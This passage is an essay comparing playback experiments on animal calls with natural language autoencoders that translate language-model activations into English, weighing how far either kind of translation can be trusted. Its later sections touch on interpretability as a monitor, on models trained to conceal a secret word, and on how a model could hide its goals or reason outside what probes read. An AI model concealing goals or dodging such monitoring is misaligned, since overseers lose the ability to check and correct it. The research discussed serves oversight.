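This shows that two calls are roughly synonymous, but not what either means. In the swamp example, it would be like learning that an unknown language has two words for the same animal, but not which animal. Two calls that evoked the same kind of fear, or gave the same command, could also have appeared synonymous.

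Suzuki describes a 1999 experiment that connected Diana monkeys' calls to something outside their own repertoire. Researchers played the monkeys an alarm call and later a predator's voice. The monkeys reacted less to the voice if the alarm had been for the same kind of predator, presumably because they learned nothing new from it. An eagle's voice doesn't sound like a monkey's eagle alarm, so the monkeys must have connected the two by something other than sound. That could still be a kind of fear, since a monkey already frightened of eagles may not become much more frightened on hearing one.

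### Sticks that move like snakes

The Japanese tit, a small songbird, has a harsh call that it gives only to snakes. In *シジュウカラ,仲間の声から「ヘビ」をイメージ!* (2018), an account for birdwatchers of his own experiment, Suzuki compares his method to a trick one could play on a hiker. Someone who points at a black rucksack on the path and shouts "Bear!" may get the hiker to see a bear. Suzuki played the snake call to wild tits, and when a bird came near the speaker, he pulled a 20-centimetre stick up a tree trunk on a string. He repeated this with other calls and other movements, and counted how many birds approached the stick:

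| Movement of the stick | Snake call | General alarm call | Call to gather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up a tree trunk | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Along the ground | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 | – |
| Swinging in a bush | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | – |

If the snake call and the general alarm were equally likely to draw birds to the stick on the trunk, a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 1 would happen about once in 19,000 experiments. The rest of the table rules out other explanations. Tits also give the general alarm to dangerous animals, such as crows and martens, so being alarmed is not enough to make a bird inspect a stick. Tits that heard the snake call ignored the swinging stick, so the call doesn't make them curious about everything that moves.

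Another possibility is a chain of reflexes in which the call makes a bird look down, and the bird then approaches because it happens to see something slithering. Tits do tend to look at the ground after snake calls. After general alarms they scan from side to side, which should have helped them notice a stick on a trunk, yet only one of the 12 approached it. Suzuki concludes that the snake call evokes a visual "search image" of a snake.

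This goes slightly further than the data. The call might just make birds more responsive to slithering movements without giving them a mental image. Suzuki also didn't test the stick without a call, which would have shown how the birds normally treat it. But the difference between an image of a snake and a readiness for snakes matters little to a translator, because either way the birds act on the call as information about snakes.

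The command reading does worse here than it did with the vervets, because tits respond differently depending on where they are. *Assessment of predation risk through referential communication in incubating birds* reports an earlier experiment in which females sitting on eggs left the nestbox immediately on hearing the snake call, and then all gazed at the ground. During general alarms, most stayed in the box and looked out of the entrance. Both responses make sense, because a snake can enter a nestbox and a crow can't. No single command, such as "leave" or "approach", covers what tits do after a snake call. A broader command, such as "do whatever the situation requires about a snake", would cover it but already refers to the snake.

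Suzuki later got similar results with coal tits, which live alongside Japanese tits and overhear their calls. The coal tits approached snakelike sticks after hearing a Japanese tit's snake call but not after its other calls. The caller presumably wasn't addressing them. A playback therefore shows what a listener can learn from a call, which may not be what the caller was trying to convey, if it was trying to convey anything.

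Emotion and reference can also occur together, as when a person shouts "Snake!" *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls…* (2025) reports evidence of both in response to alarm calls, though from only one animal, a bonobo.

### Elephants and their names

In *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024) first collected 469 low-pitched rumbles from wild elephants in Kenya where they were confident which elephant the caller was addressing. A program trained on the acoustics identified the addressee of 27.5% of test calls, compared with an average of 8% when the researchers scrambled the acoustic measurements.

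They then played rumbles to 17 elephants from a speaker about 50 metres away, with the real caller out of sight. Most heard one call addressed to them and, at least a week apart, one that the same caller had addressed to another elephant. The call addressed to another elephant is the null comparison. Using the same caller matters because Stoeger and Baotic (2017), in *Male African elephants discriminate and prefer vocalizations of unfamiliar females*, had found that elephants react differently to familiar and unfamiliar voices.

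After a call addressed to them, the elephants approached sooner (a hazard ratio of 8.77), answered sooner (7.45) and produced 2.41 times as many calls. The first ratio means that, at any given moment, an elephant that had not yet approached was nearly nine times as likely to start. That estimate is very rough because there were so few animals. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 45.

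The elephants did not become alert significantly faster, and they did not stay alert longer. Pardo and colleagues tested five responses without correcting for the number of tests. Multiplying each p-value by five, a strict correction, leaves both significant results about speed below the usual threshold of 0.05, though the p-value for approaching rises to 0.045.

The design controls for arousal fairly well. Most of the recordings served as the "addressed" call for one elephant and the comparison call for another, so an unusually loud or urgent rumble would have raised response scores in both conditions. The analysis also controlled for the relationship between the caller and the elephant it originally addressed, in case mothers, for example, use a special tone with their young.

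But the calls may not contain names. In *Elephants may call each other by name* (2025), the zoologist Yossi Yovel suggests that a caller might say "hi hi hi" to one elephant and "hey hey hey" to another. A program could then identify the addressee from the greeting. An elephant might also respond more strongly to the greeting it usually gets from that caller, so the playback can't distinguish a greeting from a name. Yovel argues that more than one caller should use the same name for an elephant, and the evidence for this is weak. When the program's training data included no calls from the same caller to the same elephant, it identified the addressee correctly 1.1% of the time, compared with 1.4% for scrambled measurements.

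Calls from different elephants to the same addressee were slightly more alike than calls to different addressees. Pardo suggests that elephants may use related nicknames, as people use Liz, Elizabeth and Ellie. To test this, researchers would have to find the part of the rumble that acts as a name, which they have not yet managed, and put it into another elephant's voice. The addressee should still respond if that part is a name, but might not if it is only one caller's habitual greeting. For now, it is safer to translate the call as "this call is for you" than as a name.

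### Clever Hans and blind scoring

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse needed to see somebody who knew the answer. In one series of tests with numbers on cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% when the questioner didn't. People unknowingly made a tiny movement when the taps reached the right number, and the horse stopped when he saw it. Because the questioners were supplying the answers, his correct responses kept seeming to confirm an ability that people had projected onto him.

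Hiding the speaker removes some of these cues, but the people who score the responses can also see what they expect to see. Deciding whether an elephant is "approaching" or "vigilant" is partly a matter of judgment. Pardo and colleagues therefore had someone disguise the recordings so that the observers did not know which call was which until they had finished all the trials and scored all the videos.

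This is harder to arrange with a stick on a string. Whoever pulled it could presumably hear which call was playing, and might have unintentionally made the stick move more like a snake after snake calls. This is very unlikely to explain a difference of 11 birds to 1, but pulling the stick with a motor would rule it out.

Research on dogs that press buttons to play recorded words has begun to control for such cues. Pilcher describes a study in which dogs responded appropriately to words like "outside" whether their owner or a stranger pressed the button, so they weren't just reading their owner. Critics of the study point out that this doesn't show what the words mean to a dog. A dog that looks at the door on hearing "outside" may take the word to mean a place, an activity or simply that the door is about to open.

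### The Doctor Dolittle challenge

In 2023, Yovel and the biologist Oded Rechavi proposed a harder test for machines that communicate with animals, the "Doctor Dolittle challenge". The machine must use the animals' own signals rather than teach them new ones, it must do so in several kinds of situation, and the animals must respond as they would to one of their own species. Talking buttons fail the first requirement because they use human words. Playing alarm calls to vervets does well on the first and third requirements but covers only one kind of situation.

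A machine could meet all three without producing a translation. It might learn which call usually follows which and keep an animal engaged for hours, while its operators had no idea what the exchange was about. In 2021, researchers off Alaska played a recorded contact call to a humpback whale called Twain, who answered 36 times over about 20 minutes and roughly matched the intervals between the playbacks. This shows that a whale will take turns with a loudspeaker. But the experiment used only one whale and one type of call, so it can't show whether the call means "hello", "where are you?" or "go away".

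The annual Coller-Dolittle Prize now encourages work of this kind. Laela Sayigh's team won it in 2025 for research, described by Pilcher, on dolphins off Florida. The team played shared whistles underwater and watched the dolphins with drones. Its 2025 preprint suggests that one whistle may be an alarm, because dolphins tended to avoid it, and that another may be a kind of query that dolphins make when they hear something unexpected. These readings are tentative and cover only two of the shared whistles. Dolphins might also avoid a whistle because it means "go away" or because they dislike the loudspeaker, though the second explanation wouldn't fit if they didn't avoid other whistles played through it.

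Several leading field researchers think the goal itself is mistaken. In *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, the dolphin researcher Stephanie King calls talk of "cracking" animal language misleading. Dolphins process sound differently from people, and King would rather understand their communication on its own terms. Joyce Poole, a co-author of the elephant study, calls trying to talk to animals "kind of gimmicky". Luke Rendell warns that some organizations now treat decoding as inevitable, and that similar overreach has damaged the field before.

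These objections are mostly to conversation and publicity, not to playback itself. A biologist can play a call to find out what it does without trying to converse with the animal. But a successful method could be abused. César Rodríguez-Garavito, who works on the legal side of animal communication, told The Guardian that people might use it to lure or manipulate animals for entertainment.

### Whether observation could replace playback

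Paradise and colleagues argue that researchers should avoid playback where they can, partly because it can harm the animals. They cite a study in which male sperm whales broke off feeding and resting dives and gathered together when they heard killer whale calls. This response is also fairly good evidence of what those calls mean to sperm whales. Toadfish that heard dolphins had higher levels of a stress hormone, and song sparrows exposed to predator sounds over a long period produced 40% fewer young. Prolonged exposure is much worse than hearing two rumbles a week or more apart, but Paradise and colleagues also cite evidence that playbacks can affect an animal for years.

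Playback can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Marmosets that heard recordings of friendly calls every day became friendlier as a group. An experimenter studying what those calls mean would have been partly observing a culture that the playback had created.

Paradise and colleagues also have a mathematical argument that observation may be nearly as good. They assume a loss between 0 and 1 that measures how badly a translation fits the available observations, such as where the animals were or what they were eating. Suppose that $n$ experiments are enough to find the best translator in a family, learning $b$ bits about it per experiment. An observation costs at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of what an experiment costs, and the observers have only $1/c$ of the experimenters' budget. With 99% probability, the translator $\hat f$ chosen from observations satisfies

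$$\ell(\hat f) \le \ell(f^\star) + \sqrt{\varepsilon c\left(\frac{3b}{2} + \frac{10}{n}\right)},$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss and $f^\star$ is the translator that the experimenters found. The reasoning is short. The smaller budget buys $n/(\varepsilon c)$ observations, and the gap shrinks with the square root of that number, by the same general guarantee that covers training a translator on the shuffle test.

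In their example, each experiment provides one bit, which is as much as any yes-or-no question can. The observers have a quarter of the budget, and an observation costs 1/2400 as much as an experiment. For large $n$, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 1.5}{2400}} = 0.05.$$

The budget for 250 playbacks could instead fund 600,000 observations, which would achieve a loss within about 0.05 of what 1,000 playbacks would achieve. This difference hardly matters if the best available translator has a loss of 0.5, but it might double a loss of 0.05. Paradise and colleagues accept that experiments could become worthwhile once translators are more than about 90% accurate.

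The result depends heavily on the cost ratio. If an observation costs a hundredth as much as an experiment, the guaranteed gap rises to 0.24, and at a tenth it is 0.77, which is almost useless. Passive recordings of whales may well be cheap enough, but observations that identify who was calling to whom cost much more. The elephant researchers got 469 suitable calls from recordings made in several periods between 1986 and 2022 and ran 34 playback trials, which is about 14 calls per trial rather than 2,400.

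A larger problem is that, as with the shuffle test, a low loss doesn't guarantee a correct translation. Paradise and colleagues concede that interaction may still be particularly useful in some cases, such as fine distinctions and counterfactuals, and may reduce the computation needed.

Biologists use playback mainly to test counterfactuals. In the wild, Japanese tits give the snake call only when there is a snake, so more recordings would not separate the effect of the call from the effect of the snake. To learn what the call does by itself, researchers have to play it when no snake is there. The stick experiment went further and presented the birds with a combination of sound and movement that they would almost never meet in a forest.

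A sensible compromise would be to use recordings to narrow the possible translations to a few, then play sounds only where those few predict different responses. In the best case, ten playbacks would be enough to choose among about a thousand candidates.

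## Translating a language model's activations into English and back

One program can describe a language model's activation, which is a list of numbers, in English, and a second can turn the English back into an activation. Researchers can then easily compute the distance between the two activations. Biologists can play calls to whales, but nobody can turn an English translation back into a call and measure how far it is from the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on this idea and published them in May 2026. Slava Chalnev independently arrived at a very similar design.

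Anthropic reasons in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its announcement for general readers, that nobody can check an explanation of an activation directly, because nobody knows which thoughts the activation encodes. It therefore counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The method works only to the extent that an accurate reconstruction is evidence that the English is true.

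### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model it explains. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into four or five short snippets of English text. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector and contains a placeholder. A language model normally starts by converting each word of its prompt into an embedding, but here the program inserts the activation in place of the placeholder's embedding.

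The reconstructor turns the explanation, its only input, back into an activation. It is a copy of the model's layers up to the one that the original activation came from, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. It then multiplies its last activation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector to estimate the original.

Let $h$ be an activation, scaled to length 1, and let $z$ be an explanation that the verbalizer, AV, writes for it. The reconstructor, AR, returns $\mathrm{AR}(z)$. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two:

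$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right].$$

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

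The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from the explanations. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

The loss never compares an explanation with the text the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that nothing in the objective requires an explanation to be readable, "or even to bear any semantic relation to the content" of the activation. A verbalizer could describe every text about dogs as a recipe and every recipe as a text about dogs, and if the reconstructor learned the same swap, the loss would not change. In the same way, the French–English system that swapped cats and dogs had a perfect round trip.

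### A first draft by Claude

Something other than the loss must therefore keep the explanations sensible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word, and it produced nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

They solved this with a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, what a language model "must be thinking about" at the cut. One text about Korean court history stops at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's summary includes the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

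Claude never saw the activations, so the pairs are not true parallel data, although they look like it. Claude read the text and guessed how another model would interpret it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this introduces unknown biases. If the activations encoded something Claude would not expect, the warm start would contain no example of how to describe it.

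A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to this first draft. In outline, the verbalizer maximizes

$$-\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2 - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\mathrm{AV}_0(\cdot \mid h)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{AV}_0$ is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The purpose is to keep the text readable. But the penalty compares what the two versions would write about the same activation, so it also discourages the verbalizer from changing its mind about the content. If the explanations are true, much of the credit probably belongs to Claude's guesses.

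Further training raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

A high score might still come from a hidden code, like the faint colours that let one system rebuild photographs from street maps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence that the reconstructor was using the ordinary content of the text, but not that the content was true, because a false claim is still false when paraphrased and just as useful to the reconstructor.

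### How often the explanations are wrong

Many claims in an explanation are about the text the model was reading, so people can check them. One prompt contained a line of verse about a man who grabs a carrot. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produced an explanation that quoted a line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer as if it were from the prompt, but the prompt doesn't contain that line.

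To measure how common such confabulations are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out the checkable claims and judge each one. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that Haiku judged 64% of claims about a text's theme to be right, compared with 28% of claims about a particular person or thing and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were at least close to the subject, so the translations are much more reliable for the gist of a text than for names.

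When the researchers ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one), claims that appeared at several positions were right more often than claims that appeared once. Repetition is a useful sign that a claim is true, but it is much weaker evidence than the agreement of the four sealed Assyrian translations, because one verbalizer wrote all ten explanations and neighbouring activations contain much of the same information. A verbalizer that tends to mistake court records for novels could make that mistake at every token.

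Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on the right subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. If reconstruction depended much more on true claims than on false ones, training should have reduced confabulation, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the FVE rose.

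Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran a harsher version of this test on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. He replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive, recovering a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

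Part of the problem is in the activations themselves. Dingeto trained probes to read content directly from them, and the probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the gist. If a name is missing from the activation, a faithful verbalizer would leave it out, but these verbalizers write in the style of Claude's summaries, which are full of specifics.

### Starting from false explanations

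Given the penalty and the warm start, it is unclear how much an NLA's accuracy depends on Claude. Zhang and Turner tested this by using Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and changing what Claude wrote for the warm start.

In their mildest experiment, they added a sentence inspired by the Roman senator Cato to every one of Claude's summaries: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer ended every explanation with it. The sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total. They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries in a way that would be hard to remove. This took a little longer to fade, with Carthage appearing in 9% of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, two explanations in 1,000 mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed love for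 it.

This is encouraging, since training removed the views on Carthage that Claude had attributed to Qwen, which presumably has none. But this happened because the explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same every time gives no information about which activation produced it. Training replaced it with words that varied with the activation. A false statement that varies with the activation does give information, so the same pressure wouldn't favor removing it.

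In the decisive experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the NLAs were trained, another Claude model judged their claims about 1,000 new texts. Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because nobody knows for certain what is true of the activation.

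| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The pair that started from falsehoods almost caught up with the ordinary pair in reconstruction, although more than 99% of its claims remained implausible. No one could tell from the final scores, 0.70 and 0.68, that the ordinary pair's claims were about ten times as likely to be true. Even the ordinary pair's share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds during training. The penalty may have helped preserve the falsehoods, because it keeps a verbalizer close to its initial descriptions whether or not they are true.

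Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations for the high score. One is that most of it comes from a few true words. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. For a passage on fitness training that stops in the middle of the word "exercise", both NLAs got the final fragment, "exer", right and most of the rest wrong. Another NLA, whose warm start used only the part of each summary about the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The other explanation is that Claude's falsehoods were systematic. If it tends to tell one kind of lie about textiles and another about fitness, the reconstructor can learn to infer the true topic from the lie, as in the dogs-and-recipes example.

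The experiment has clear limits. Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and Zhang and Turner used 20,000 documents where Anthropic had used 100,000. Their ordinary NLA was also far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, although the two studies used different judges. A larger reconstructor might make better use of true details, which would widen the gap between 0.68 and 0.70. And nobody would begin training an NLA on lies in practice. But even an atypical result counts against the score, because it shows that a pair can reconstruct well while nearly everything it writes is false. Reconstruction therefore cannot be what makes a good NLA's explanations true.

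### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this would be a problem even if every claim about the text were correct. Suppose an explanation says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation by narrowing down where it lies among all possible activations, and the second describes what the activation does. If the first part already gives the reconstructor all the information it needs, deleting the second would not change the score. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

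Their other example comes from earlier research in which a model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first represents Texas and then answers "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both describe Texas, but only the first explains why Texas came up. If both phrases led to the same reconstruction, they would get the same score.

Šekrst and Geld read the deletion experiment the same way. They argue that if the reconstructor were sensitive to truth itself, a false claim on the right subject should do no better than an unrelated one. The false claim does better, as we would expect if the reconstructor is sensitive only to closeness to the original activation. True claims about a text do best because they are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the text, and nobody has run the experiment on claims about what the model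 intends.

The argument proves that the score doesn't check such claims, but not that they are usually false. The reconstructor begins as a copy of a model that already understands English, so learning to use the ordinary sense of "softening bad news" is much easier than learning a new one. Similarly, in the toy problem with lower-case and capital letters, networks could have learned either of two perfect solutions, but they reliably learned the intended one from a good start. An NLA may describe purposes correctly for a similar reason, but we would need other evidence to know that it does.

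The explanations might also contain little about the model's own thinking. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites work by Audrey Anurin, who fed explanations from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. Reconstruction lost only about 20 to 60% of the improvement it had gained from reinforcement learning. Anurin concluded that much of the reconstruction came from common-sense summaries of the prompt. Such a summary would suit almost any model that had read the same text, so it is a poor guide to how one particular model interpreted the text internally.

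### A line-up of true and false accounts

Denamganaï tested a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA using 40 real conversations between people and chatbots. Each test compared the verbalizer's own explanation of an activation with up to eight rival accounts. As in a police line-up, the result means more if the rivals resemble the explanation being tested. The reconstructor turned each account into a vector, and the account whose vector was closest to the real activation won.

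This judge has advantages over any human reader because it learned all the patterns in the verbalizer's output while training alongside it, and it can compare each account with the activation itself.

When the rivals were explanations of activations from other conversations, the true explanation won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model change one, two or four claims in the true explanation and leave nearly everything else unchanged. In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". Against these rivals, the true explanation won between 56% and 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With a single false claim, it won 60.2% of the time, but the 95% interval of 47% to 73% includes 50%.

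The angles between the vectors show why. The reconstruction of an unedited explanation was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Denamganaï measured how much various changes added to that error:

| Account given to the reconstructor | Added error |
|---|---|
| The explanation with one claim made false | 0.06° |
| A light paraphrase meant to keep every claim | 1.78° |
| An explanation from another conversation | 23.86° |

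A true account in different words affected the reconstructor's output far more than a false account in nearly the same words. Both had very little effect compared with a change of subject.

Winning all 320 comparisons is less impressive than it sounds, because picking one account out of nine takes only 3.2 bits of information, and a topic such as trademark law easily provides that much. Chalnev had used explanations to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates, and succeeded 95.7% of the time. Although that task takes about ten bits, he saw the result mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

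The 60% figure may understate how well the reconstructor recognizes a true claim, because Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's own explanation was true. Such explanations often contain confabulations, so some of the edits probably replaced one false claim with another, and even a perfect judge of truth would have had no reason to prefer either version. The line-ups were also small. Only 35 conversations had a usable rival with one false claim. All the claims were about the text, so it is unknown how the judge would do with claims about a model's plans.

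Denamganaï proposes adding such rivals to the training and rewarding a verbalizer only if its explanation supports the true account more than slightly false ones. This seems sensible for claims about the text, but for claims about the model's intentions, someone would first have to know which account was true.

### Training the model to be easier to read

Dingeto tried two ways of improving the NLA. The first rewarded the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. This led the verbalizer to merge and rearrange sentences, which raised the reward without improving the individual claims. The second trained the model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions, which removed content that a probe could previously read.

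He then built a small test world by filling in the blanks of fixed templates, so he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes made of false words that the reconstruction relied on. One code used a blank whose contents the model had not read yet. A separately trained reconstructor, given the same explanations, got little from the coded words but could still use the true ones. Swapping reconstructors is a useful check because it can expose a code that survives paraphrasing.

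Dingeto's remedy is to train the model whose activations we want to read. His method, called RECAP, attaches simple linear predictors to one layer while the model trains. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\phi$ for those of the predictors, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}(h(\theta), y),$$

where the first term measures how well the model predicts text, the second measures how well the predictors recover chosen facts $y$ from the activation, and $w$ sets the balance. The model has to keep those facts in a form that a simple predictor can read. Dingeto tested the result with fresh probes, in case the model and the original predictors had developed a code of their own.

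This worked almost perfectly in the test world, where new NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly nearly 100% of the time and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a very small real language model, the verbalizer's stated words were true about 45% of the time, compared with 6% without the extra training. Fresh probes did better, ranking a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. When Dingeto inserted false claims into explanations, choosing those that hurt the reconstruction score least, the probe still ranked the truth higher about 95% of the time, while on the ordinary model it did no better than guessing.

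Keeping 64 chosen words readable raised Pythia's perplexity, the effective number of next words it chooses between, by about 1%. Keeping 512 readable raised it by 15 to 22%. The readability disappeared within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stayed in place.

This remedy works only for language models, since nobody can retrain sperm whales. It also requires ground truth. Dingeto could choose facts such as which words had appeared recently, because anyone can read them off the text. To keep a model's suspicion that it is being tested readable in this way, researchers would need examples labelled with whether the model had that suspicion, which is what they wanted to learn from the NLA. RECAP also certifies only what an activation stores, not how the model uses it. In Dingeto's tests, altering the readable content barely affected behaviour, so a model could in principle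 keep an accurate record in one place and do its reasoning elsewhere.

### The case for unreliable explanations

The developers of NLAs mostly agree with these criticisms of the score. Anthropic advises users to read explanations for their themes and to confirm anything important by other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat NLAs as an easy way to generate hypotheses, and they supported each case study with independent evidence, for example by changing the activation or searching the training data. Šekrst and Geld give them credit for this.

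An unreliable source of hypotheses can still be valuable. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its NLA's output repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before anything in the prompt obviously suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. They argue that an unprompted mention is better evidence than an answer to a direct question. A program asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can guess yes, but an NLA is given no such hint.

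There is also some evidence that training makes explanations more informative. On five tasks with known answers, such as working out facts about a user, the explanations became more useful as the FVE rose. Some gains were small. On one classification task, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The rate of confabulation can stay flat despite these gains, because an explanation can include more useful themes and just as many invented details.

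Šekrst and Geld reply that confirming explanations by other means works best in the cases that need it least. Researchers can look for faulty training data, but a model that hides its goals may leave no comparable evidence. They suggest reporting the parts of an explanation that identify an activation separately from those that describe its effects, and marking the descriptions of effects as untested until an experiment on the model supports them. They would also publish the error rate on checkable claims beside every explanation, as a minimum estimate of the error rate on the other claims. This is a cautious assumption, since nobody has shown that claims about a model's thinking are less accurate than claims about its text.

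Some of the best evidence for NLAs comes from *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that others had trained to conceal a particular word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of the version trained to conceal the word, and gave the difference to an NLA. It recovered the word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved the results on models not used in that training. Both versions had processed the same text, so subtraction should remove most of what a summary of the text would contain, which makes it much harder to dismiss the NLA as a summarizer. But NLAs are best at identifying themes, and a secret word is a theme. Recovering it doesn't show that an NLA could explain why a model was concealing it.

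## Outside checks on readings of a model's activations

Researchers can run something like a playback experiment on a language model by changing one of its activations partway through a task without changing the text it is reading. If an explanation of that activation is right, it should predict how the model's answer will change. This test doesn't use the reconstruction score, so an NLA's training cannot have adapted its explanations to pass the test.

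### Editing an activation

The claim that a model represents Texas before naming the capital of the state containing Dallas is based on an edit of this kind. Šekrst and Geld recount that in 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic suppressed the component of Claude Haiku 3.5 that seemed to represent Texas and added one for California, and the model then answered "Sacramento".

Many wrong readings would have failed this test. If the two components had meant only "somewhere in the South" and "somewhere in the West", swapping them would have been unlikely to produce Sacramento. But they could have meant "the capital is Austin" and "the capital is Sacramento", without representing a state. Repeating the swap with a question about the state's largest city would help distinguish these readings, because a component for California should then produce Los Angeles.

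The researchers found the components using a second network they had trained to imitate the first but built so that its parts were visible. Šekrst and Geld point out that a poor imitation would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original. The test is partly independent of the imitation because Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". However, this kind of analysis takes a lot of human effort for every prompt.

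NLAs make edits much easier, because anyone can rewrite a few lines of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the couplet about the man and the carrot. The first line ends with "grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the second with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. If $z$ is the original explanation and $z'$ the edited one, the reconstructor AR gives the direction of the edit, and the researchers added it to the real activation $h$:

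$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Taking the difference should cancel most of the errors that the two reconstructions share.

With a strong enough edit, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were incoherent, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The plan in Opus may be spread over several tokens or matter most at another layer.

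The experiment shows that the activation at the line break influences the last word of the poem. It is weaker evidence that the activation contains a plan to rhyme, because neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse", which appears in the edited explanation. A successful edit also supports only the claims that the researchers edited, so this result does not confirm the invented line about a white jacket in the same explanation.

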